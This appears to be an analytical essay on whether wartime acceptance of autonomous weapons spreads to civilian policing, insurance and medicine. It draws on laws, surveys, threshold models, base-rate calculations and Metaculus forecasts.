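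US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics, according to *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans* (Lawrence, 2026). Lawrence, writing in a partisan newsletter, warns that the agency could fit the robots with guns or explosives, but reports no plan to do so. Boston Dynamics promised in 2022 not to arm its robots or support others who do. The purchase would become relevant here if the agency asked for a weapon mount, and more so if it asked for robots that pick their own targets.

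Campaigners now use the debate about war to argue for limits at home. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, begins *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* with the November talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The piece then turns to American police, whom no law prevents from deploying armed drones and robots. If lawmakers respond, the war will have influenced civilian rules by alarming people, the opposite of what Bode predicts. That alarm may also be why armed police drones were still something to prevent in 2026, ten years after Dallas.

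### Ukraine's private air defence

Ukraine lets businesses shoot down Russian drones. By June 2026 its defence ministry had authorised 30 companies to form air defence groups, and the groups had intercepted more than 20 drones. One of the companies is Nova Poshta, the country's largest express-delivery firm. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Expands Private Air Defense to Manned Aircraft and Warhead-Equipped Interceptor Drones* describes six changes to the scheme that the government announced on 4 November. Companies may now defend other firms' sites under contract, fly crewed aircraft, fit warheads to their interceptor drones, and pass equipment to one another with the air force's approval. More kinds of company can join, and the minimum age for team members has fallen from 21 to 18.

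This is the clearest recent case of a wartime permission reaching civilian organisations, and the government widened it within months. However, only the right to use force has spread, and none of the six changes concerns autonomy. The targets are drones, the groups stay under military command, and they operate in a country under daily attack. Many Ukrainian interceptors have some AI assistance, so company staff may well get used to weapons that guide themselves, but they would be using them for the task people have accepted longest.

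Peace will be a better test of whether this acceptance spreads. If delivery firms hand back the warheads, the permission to arm drones was a wartime exception. But if they keep them and start selling protection to airports or factories abroad, armed drones will have become a commercial service, and customers will want to spend less on human operators.

### Lawyers and suppliers

There is hardly any sign of people arguing that the police may do something because the army may, which is how legal analogy would spread acceptance from war. Police and soldiers work under different law. A soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, while a police officer may generally kill only to stop a serious threat. A lawyer who cited Gaza to defend a police robot would draw the court's attention to this difference.

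Rules for new civilian technology mostly come from older civilian rules. A 2026 Ohio law requires police to have a warrant for a drone search whenever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions (Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026)). In one notable case, the government applied policing rules to a decision in war. The Justice Department's 2010 memorandum approving the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, relied partly on Supreme Court decisions about when police may use deadly force.

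Suppliers are a more plausible route, because many sell to both military and civilian customers. Palantir, whose Maven software helped to plan the strikes on Iran, also runs a data platform that helps hospitals in England's National Health Service manage waiting lists and operating theatres. Sharing a supplier does not prove that hospitals have adopted military standards. That would take evidence that the hospital software allowed the same hurried approval as the military version, or that a salesperson had cited a war to reassure a hospital. Palantir's military work has visibly caused suspicion, and was part of the reason some British doctors opposed the contract.

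### Fields that did not need a war

If a short human check can become normal without any military example, finding one in civilian life is weak evidence of spread. American health insurance shows that it can. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a system at the insurer Cigna flagged claims that did not match a list of approved tests for each diagnosis, and that company doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to

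300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

of review for the whole lot. Cigna replied that the system dealt with routine tests after patients had already had them, so it did not deny anyone care. The stakes were certainly lower than in Gaza. But the doctors' role was much like that of the Israeli officer B., and their checks were far shorter than B.'s 20 seconds. Cigna's doctors were doing this before the war in Gaza began.

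Medicine has also delegated choices that do affect who lives. The word triage comes from the surgeons of Napoleon's armies, but modern hospitals did not need a military precedent to automate parts of it. Since 2018 a formula has ranked British adults waiting for most donated livers by how much longer each would be expected to live with a transplant than without one. The formula determines who is offered a liver, though a surgeon can turn the offer down. Specialists debated and published the formula beforehand, and critics have since argued that it puts younger patients at a disadvantage. This considerable delegation of a life-and-death decision came about through the kind of open argument that Bode and Huelss find missing in air defence.

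Some of the technology in driverless cars came from military research. The Pentagon's research agency held races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and several of the engineers who took part went on to build Google's cars. But no army had established that a machine may drive among pedestrians. State regulators gave that permission, mainly because companies promised safer roads.

Self-driving cars also show how civilian authorities respond to harm. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, much as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict. In 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following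 year, while other companies continued. California could stop one operator without deciding whether to allow self-driving cars in general, but armed forces have no outside regulator with a similar power to suspend their use of a system.

### Do attitudes carry over?

Attitudes could spread from war to hospitals only if people judge the two by some common standard. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found signs of such a standard in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), a series of nine studies. Participants, mostly Americans recruited online, read about decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and were averse to machines making them in all four fields. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it persisted when the machine's decision turned out well.

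Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, or by describing it as more capable of feeling or more expert. These changes helped somewhat, but the aversion was hard to remove. This seems to contradict Rosendorf and colleagues, whose respondents switched to the autonomous drone in large numbers once they read that it made fewer mistakes. But the questions differed. Someone may think that a machine ought not to make such decisions and still pick it when the only alternative kills more villagers.

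In later experiments, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, found that people approved less when an AI decided to withdraw life support than when a doctor did. This held even when the AI only made a recommendation. The difference disappeared when the decision was to keep life support on. People apparently mind a machine's decision much less when it keeps someone alive, which may help explain why missile defence has troubled them so little.

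These findings are compatible with acceptance spreading from war to civilian decisions. If battlefield success convinced people that machines can think, they might trust machines more in medicine. But people also distinguish sharply between fields. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support for AI that helps a professional, for example in diagnosis, than for AI that replaces judgment or threatens rights, as in security and surveillance. Military and police uses are therefore among the hardest to accept. Military use seems unlikely to make civilian uses more acceptable, though it might make other security uses seem milder by comparison.

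To test this directly, researchers would have to tell some people about a battlefield use of AI, tell others nothing, and ask both groups about AI decisions in policing or hospitals. Neither Bigman and Gray's work nor the nine-country survey of military AI included this comparison. Until someone makes it, the claim that acceptance in war changes civilian attitudes remains a guess.

### Where civilian law became stricter

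While armed forces were adopting software that proposes targets, some legislators tightened civilian rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

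The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies if a police force or hospital adopts a military system, even temporarily. This rule makes it harder for lower military standards to spread to civilian life. How well it will work is uncertain, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026.

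California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve a request by itself, so the law makes roughly the same distinction as Laakasuo's participants did.

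The California law is stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a doctor must look at the individual case before refusing a treatment. Neither legislature set a minimum time for the review, so a hurried professional could comply with either law while defeating its purpose. Still, both laws are evidence against a general decline in standards, since legislators would probably not have raised the standard for hospitals and insurers if war had been lowering it everywhere during the same years.

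### From everyday AI to war

Influence may run mainly from civilian uses of AI to military ones. Human Rights Watch notes that armed forces now work closely with companies whose products were not originally designed for war. The Pentagon put Claude, a general-purpose model that office workers use to write emails, into a targeting system. Ukrainian and Russian drones use cheap commercial computers. In the nine-country survey, a belief that AI benefits society predicted support for military AI better than hawkishness did.

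There is more evidence for this reverse route than for Bode's slippery slope, at least for technology. For attitudes, the evidence is only a correlation. People may approve of AI in war because they like AI in general, not because using it at work changed their minds about weapons. Young Americans, who use AI most, are also the most opposed to letting it select targets. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years to see whether those who start using AI at work become more accepting of it in war than those who don't.

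A common cause could produce the same pattern without either field influencing the other. Once a program can generate thousands of targets or flag thousands of claims for almost nothing, the human check becomes the most expensive part of the process, so an army short of officers and an insurer trying to cut costs will both be tempted to shorten it. Air defence crews using systems such as Phalanx were making checks of a few seconds decades before Cigna's doctors were, so the order of events does not rule out a military influence, but nothing suggests that Cigna had military systems in mind.

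## How to forecast the spread

Bode's slippery-slope prediction has no date or place, so no event could show that it was wrong. Forecasters have to replace it with narrower yes-or-no questions that an outsider could later answer. These questions leave out some of what people care about, but they make it harder to read any outcome as proof of what one already believed. They also set deadlines for the rival predictions about disasters, ceasefires and civilian life.

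### Three questions that can be scored

| Question | Deadline and place | What counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will a state let a police device kill without human approval of the target? | 31 December 2030, any US state | A law, regulation or state-approved policy expressly allows lethal force against a person whom no human has approved as the target, and stays in force for at least 90 days |
| Will the Pentagon stop requiring senior review of defensive weapons that select people? | 31 December 2028, Washington | The published text of Directive 3000.09, or its replacement, exempts such weapons without an urgent-need waiver |
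| Will governments adopt a binding rule? | 31 December 2028, Geneva | The parties to the CCW adopt a protocol that restricts autonomous weapons and binds the states that ratify it |

The third column takes the most work to write. In the police question, the word "let" is ambiguous because a state's law may not address armed drones. When North Dakota passed a law on police drones in 2015, the civil liberties group ACLU noted that many states had no drone law at all, and that others, including Florida and Utah, had one that did not mention weapons. If silence counted as permission, the answer would already have been yes. The 90-day requirement excludes a permission like San Francisco's, which lasted a week.

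The word "autonomous" causes similar trouble. In the comments on Randall's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?*, a play-money betting market, one trader asked whether a cruise missile or a Reaper drone on autopilot would count. The treaty question avoids this problem by leaving the definition to whatever text governments adopt.

A yes to the police question would show that delegation had spread to the police, but not that a war had caused it. Forecasters could add a second question about whether the bill's sponsors or its official analysis cited a military use. Without a citation, it would remain just as likely that the military and police uses had a common cause.

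### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. For the police question, a natural place to start counting is after the 2016 Dallas killing, which Har and Lauer (2022) describe in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* as the first by a police robot. Fifty states over the ten years from the start of 2017 to the end of 2026 give 500 state-years, and no state is known to have allowed what the question describes in that time.

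An estimate of zero would mean that it could never happen. Forecasters often avoid this with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials:

(0 + 1) ÷ (500 + 2) ≈ 0.2 per cent per state per year.

The four years to the end of 2030 contain another 200 state-years, so the chance that at least one state says yes is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

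That is far too high. The entire estimate comes from the one imaginary event that the rule added, because there are no real ones.

A broader set of cases includes one real event. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015), North Dakota became the first state to let police drones carry weapons, though only "less than lethal" ones such as tear gas and Tasers. The bill had begun as a ban on all weapons, and its sponsor was unhappy with the result. Counting from 2015 gives one event in 600 state-years. But allowing Tasers is far from allowing a machine to kill. If, to use invented figures, one in five such laws allowed lethal weapons and one in ten of those dropped human approval, the yearly rate would have to be divided by fifty.

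Forecasters who expect rapid spread might prefer to count self-driving cars, since states have let them make decisions that can kill people. The number of states in the last row is also invented.

| Comparable cases | Events in state-years | Yearly chance per state | At least one state by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police devices allowed to kill without approval | 0 in 500 | 0.2% | 33% |
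| Weapons allowed on police drones, divided by fifty | 1 in 600 | 0.007% | 1.3% |
| Self-driving cars (invented) | 20 in 600 | 3.5% | 99.9% |

The three answers to the same question are very different, and we can't choose between them by arithmetic. The drones are the best match, because they involve the police using force on purpose. The cars are the worst, because regulators allowed them on the road in the hope that fewer people would die. Even the drone count is uncertain, since it includes one known permission and other states may have followed North Dakota without much notice. States can also move the other way. By the time of the North Dakota law, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had banned weapons on drones outright. North Dakota's statute mentions robots as well as drones, at least in the version on FindLaw in January 2024 (*North Dakota Century Code Title 29. Judicial Procedure, Criminal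 § 29-29.4-05*).

The treaty forecast also depends, to a lesser degree, on which past cases one counts. Since 1980 the parties to the CCW have added protocols on two new subjects, blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. Two events in 46 years give a yearly chance of (2 + 1) ÷ (46 + 2), or about 6 per cent, and about 12 per cent for 2027 and 2028 together. Counting only the subjects on which the parties seriously worked towards a protocol suggests 50 per cent, because those two succeeded while anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions failed. The lower figure looks more realistic, or even a little high, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in November. ABC News reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, which has almost passed.

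The Pentagon's limit on weapons that select people has survived fourteen years and one revision. The rule of succession therefore gives about a 6 per cent chance that it will end in a given year, or 12 per cent over two years. The defence secretary's demand for speed is a reason for a somewhat higher estimate.

### Thresholds

These calculations treat each state as if it decided alone, but legislators and generals watch one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), presents a model for such situations and uses a riot to explain it.

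A person's threshold is the number of other people who must join a riot before that person does. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

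In general, if F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds average 25 and follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 12, the equation settles at about four rioters. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. So disagreement within a group can matter more than its average opinion, and in the nine-country survey nearly all the variation in support for military AI was within countries, not between them.

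Granovetter concluded from this that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group ends up doing, and his warning applies to all three views of norms. If no army copies Ukraine's autonomous drones, the reason could be a strong norm, or it could be that no army was willing to follow a single example. If many armies copy them, most may still have preferred that nobody did. A forecaster should therefore spend less time on average opinion and more on who would plausibly go second. For example, if San Francisco had kept its policy on lethal robots, the useful question would have been which city would adopt a similar policy after seeing just one other city do so.

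Thresholds are hard to observe before people act, so researchers have created small societies under controlled conditions. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

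The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group made up of less than 25 per cent confederates and another with at least 25 per cent. In the groups below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In all five groups at or above 25 per cent, most of the ordinary participants switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

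Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect the 25 per cent figure to be universal, although campaigners like the idea of such a rule. In their model it depends partly on how many past encounters people remember when they choose. Participants in their experiment also had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money when they failed to match their partner. A general who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill has a reason to hold out, and armies do not lose money whenever their rules differ. Participants also had equal influence, unlike governments.

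*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports a later experiment that gradually changed laboratory participants' preferences, so that each had to weigh the benefit of breaking a norm against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the groups. When participants could set the penalty, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The result is encouraging for the theory but less so for anyone forecasting wars, because the experimenters knew the benefits and penalties that each participant faced.

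Institutions can also prevent tipping. A clear majority of governments in Geneva backed negotiations in November, far more than Centola's threshold of a quarter or the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest. Løvold describes how consensus decision-making turned that support into an agreement with no settled legal status. When any state can block a decision, the outcome depends on the state with the highest threshold. A threshold model is more useful for treaties outside the CCW, which willing states can join one by one.

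### A survey that could separate war from trust in AI

Opinion about AI weapons follows opinion about AI in general, so a rise in acceptance after a war may have little to do with the war. A repeat survey could separate the war's effect from changes in general opinion about AI if it asked about three kinds of AI in a country at war and in a similar country at peace.

| Share who approve of | Country at war, before and after | Country at peace, before and after | Extra rise in the country at war |
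|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose their own targets | 30, then 44 | 30, then 36 | 8 points |
| Police software that chooses whom to stop | 25, then 33 | 25, then 30 | 3 points |
| Software that plans bus routes | 60, then 66 | 60, then 65 | 1 point |

The one-point difference on bus routes measures how much more people in the country at war came to favor AI for other reasons. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 7 points on weapons and 2 points on the police, and those 2 points are the spread to civilian life.

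Unfortunately, an ordinary poll would miss an effect that small. A percentage based on 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the estimate for the police combines eight such percentages. If they all came from separate samples, its margin would be

3 × √8 ≈ 8.5 points.

Reducing that from 8.5 points to 2 would take about (8.5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 18 times as many people, or 18,000 in each country and round. Interviewing the same people in every round would reduce that number considerably, because their stable opinions would cancel out.

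The survey should ask people how much they trust AI, but adjusting the results for their answers could hide part of the war's effect. If success in battle convinces people that AI is reliable, trust is one of the ways the war changes their minds, and the adjustment would remove that part of the effect. It is safer to report the results both with and without the adjustment.

Jungherr and colleagues finished almost all their interviews just before the war with Iran, so their survey can serve as a baseline. Repeating it in the same nine countries would show how answers changed in the United States, which fought the war, compared with countries that did not. Their tests of the questionnaire suggest scoring lethal and non-lethal uses separately, because averages on the combined scale are not strictly comparable between countries. The repeat should also include questions about police and hospitals,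 and cover more countries, such as Ukraine, Israel and South Korea.

A single survey before a war cannot show that opinion in two countries was changing at the same pace, and nobody knows where the next war will be, so the survey would have to run every year in many places. It should also continue for at least a year after a ceasefire to find out whether wartime acceptance fades.

### Signs to watch, most useful first

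A sign is more useful the more likely it is when spread is coming than when it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives the police question a 2 per cent chance, and a state police force then invites bids for a drone that can attack people without an operator. If such a notice is ten times as likely when permission is coming as when it is not, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 per cent. If a growing fleet of camera drones is only 1.2 times as likely, it raises the forecast to only about 2.4 per cent. These figures are also invented, but the difference in weight between the two signs is realistic.

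| Sign | If repeated use sets the standard | If the norm survives being broken | If acceptance follows results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Procurement terms | Buyers ask for an unattended mode as routine, in wording taken from older weapons | Buyers require human approval and pay for the staff and screens it needs | Buyers specify error rates and leave the human role open |
| 2. Official responses to accidents | Agencies fix the software and keep the division of work | Agencies restore a human step and keep it | Agencies suspend the system until it tests better |
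| 3. Default settings | The device starts in automatic mode | The device starts by asking for approval, and only a senior officer can change that | The setting changes with the threat |
| 4. Liability rules | The operator takes the blame, or nobody does | Whoever removed the human step is liable | Liability depends on whether a person would have done worse |
| 5. Police drone programmes | Weapons appear on camera drones with little debate | Legislatures ban weapons before police ask for them | Police get weapons only where they face armed attack |

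Procurement terms come first because an agency has to write them down, often publicly, before it gets the device, and then spend money on them. Responses to accidents are rarer, but an accident forces officials to choose. These responses are best judged a year or two later, since almost every agency promises changes in the first week.

Default settings are closest to what people do, and would be the best indicator if outsiders could see them. Outsiders can usually see them only in captured or recovered equipment. Liability rules change slowly and mostly after harm has occurred, so they are more useful for confirming a shift than for predicting one. They matter more in civilian life, where an insurer can make a risky practice too expensive.

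The number of police drones is the easiest indicator to track and the least informative. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire services, were moving toward sending drones out ahead of their crews, according to Techdirt. These drones carry cameras, so their number reflects cheap technology more than permission to kill.

Changes in what campaigners worry about are a modest extra clue. Around the time of the North Dakota law in 2015, the ACLU said that people in the drone business never seriously discussed arming police drones. In June 2026 Guariglia, in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, warned that legislators had "precious little time". Campaigners have reason to sound urgent, but they had the same reason in 2015, so that alone doesn't explain the change.

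### What forecasters have said so far

Most public forecasts on the subject come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate probabilities. It publishes the median of their estimates, with more weight on recent ones, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

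The record is very short. Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* drew 15 forecasters, who put the chance at 17 per cent. The society took none, so the score is

(0.17 − 0)² ≈ 0.03.

That looks good, but anyone who had simply said that nothing would happen would have scored 0.

In Anthony's *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge …?* (2018), 96 forecasters expected about six of the ten companies to promise not to build autonomous weapons, but only two did. People who forecast AI may have overestimated how readily companies would give up military work, though one miss is not enough to establish a bias.

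Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty … before 2031?* (2021), which is still open, asks about a ban on autonomous weapons. In October 2025, 48 forecasters put the chance at 5 per cent, down from 11 per cent about a year earlier. The fall looks sensible now that the United States has voted against the UN resolution and helped to weaken the Geneva text.

Forecasters also expect fully autonomous lethal weapons fairly soon. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous … weapon systems?* (2025) was May 2031, with the middle half of the probability between 2029 and 2037, but only 17 people had answered. Russia, a G-20 member, has been testing drones that find and strike targets on their own since at least May 2026, so the answer may depend on when a trial counts as fielding.

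Another user, Wombat, asked *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?*, and the estimate rose from 68 per cent in late 2024 to 80 per cent in October 2025. A terrorist attack would count as yes but might well lead to a ban, so a high estimate does not imply that anyone will accept such killings.

Some forecasting questions are hard to resolve even after they close. In Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, 124 people together put the probability at 38 per cent, but the question was not resolved when it closed. Resolving it would require knowing which mode a weapon was in when it killed its target. None of these forecasts covers whether a police force will be allowed to let a machine choose whom to kill, so the police question would fill a gap.

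### Where forecasting fails

The first difficulty is that few cases exist. Suppose one forecaster puts the police question at 1 per cent and another puts it at 5. If the answer is no, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, which is almost no evidence about who understood the world better. It would take hundreds of similar questions to find out. Asking about each state separately helps less than it seems to, because one national scandal could change the answer in many states at once.

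Secrecy distorts both the forecasts and the scoring. If only half of all cases become public, a count of known cases will put the base rate at half its true level. Secrecy can also cause a question to be scored wrongly. For example, the answer to whether the United States would adopt targeted killing in 2001 would have depended on leaks, because President Bush authorised it in secret. The three questions here depend on published texts, so they are easy to score but don't cover practice that nobody writes down.

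The same episode shows how a shock can upset a forecast based on a norm's past record. By the summer of 2001 the assassination ban had mostly held for 25 years. The rule of succession would have put the chance of a reversal in the next year at 1 ÷ 27, or about 4 per cent, but the reversal came within weeks.

A forecaster can at least leave room for shocks. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack terrible enough to change the politics of policing, and that after such an attack the chance of a yes to the police question would be 20 per cent. Over four years the chance of at least one attack is

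1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent.

Combining that with the 1.3 per cent estimate from police drones for the years without an attack gives

(0.185 × 20) + (0.815 × 1.3) ≈ 4.8 per cent.

The two new inputs are guesses, but about 5 per cent is a more defensible forecast than 1.3 per cent. More than three-quarters of that 5 per cent comes from an event that does not appear in any count of past cases.
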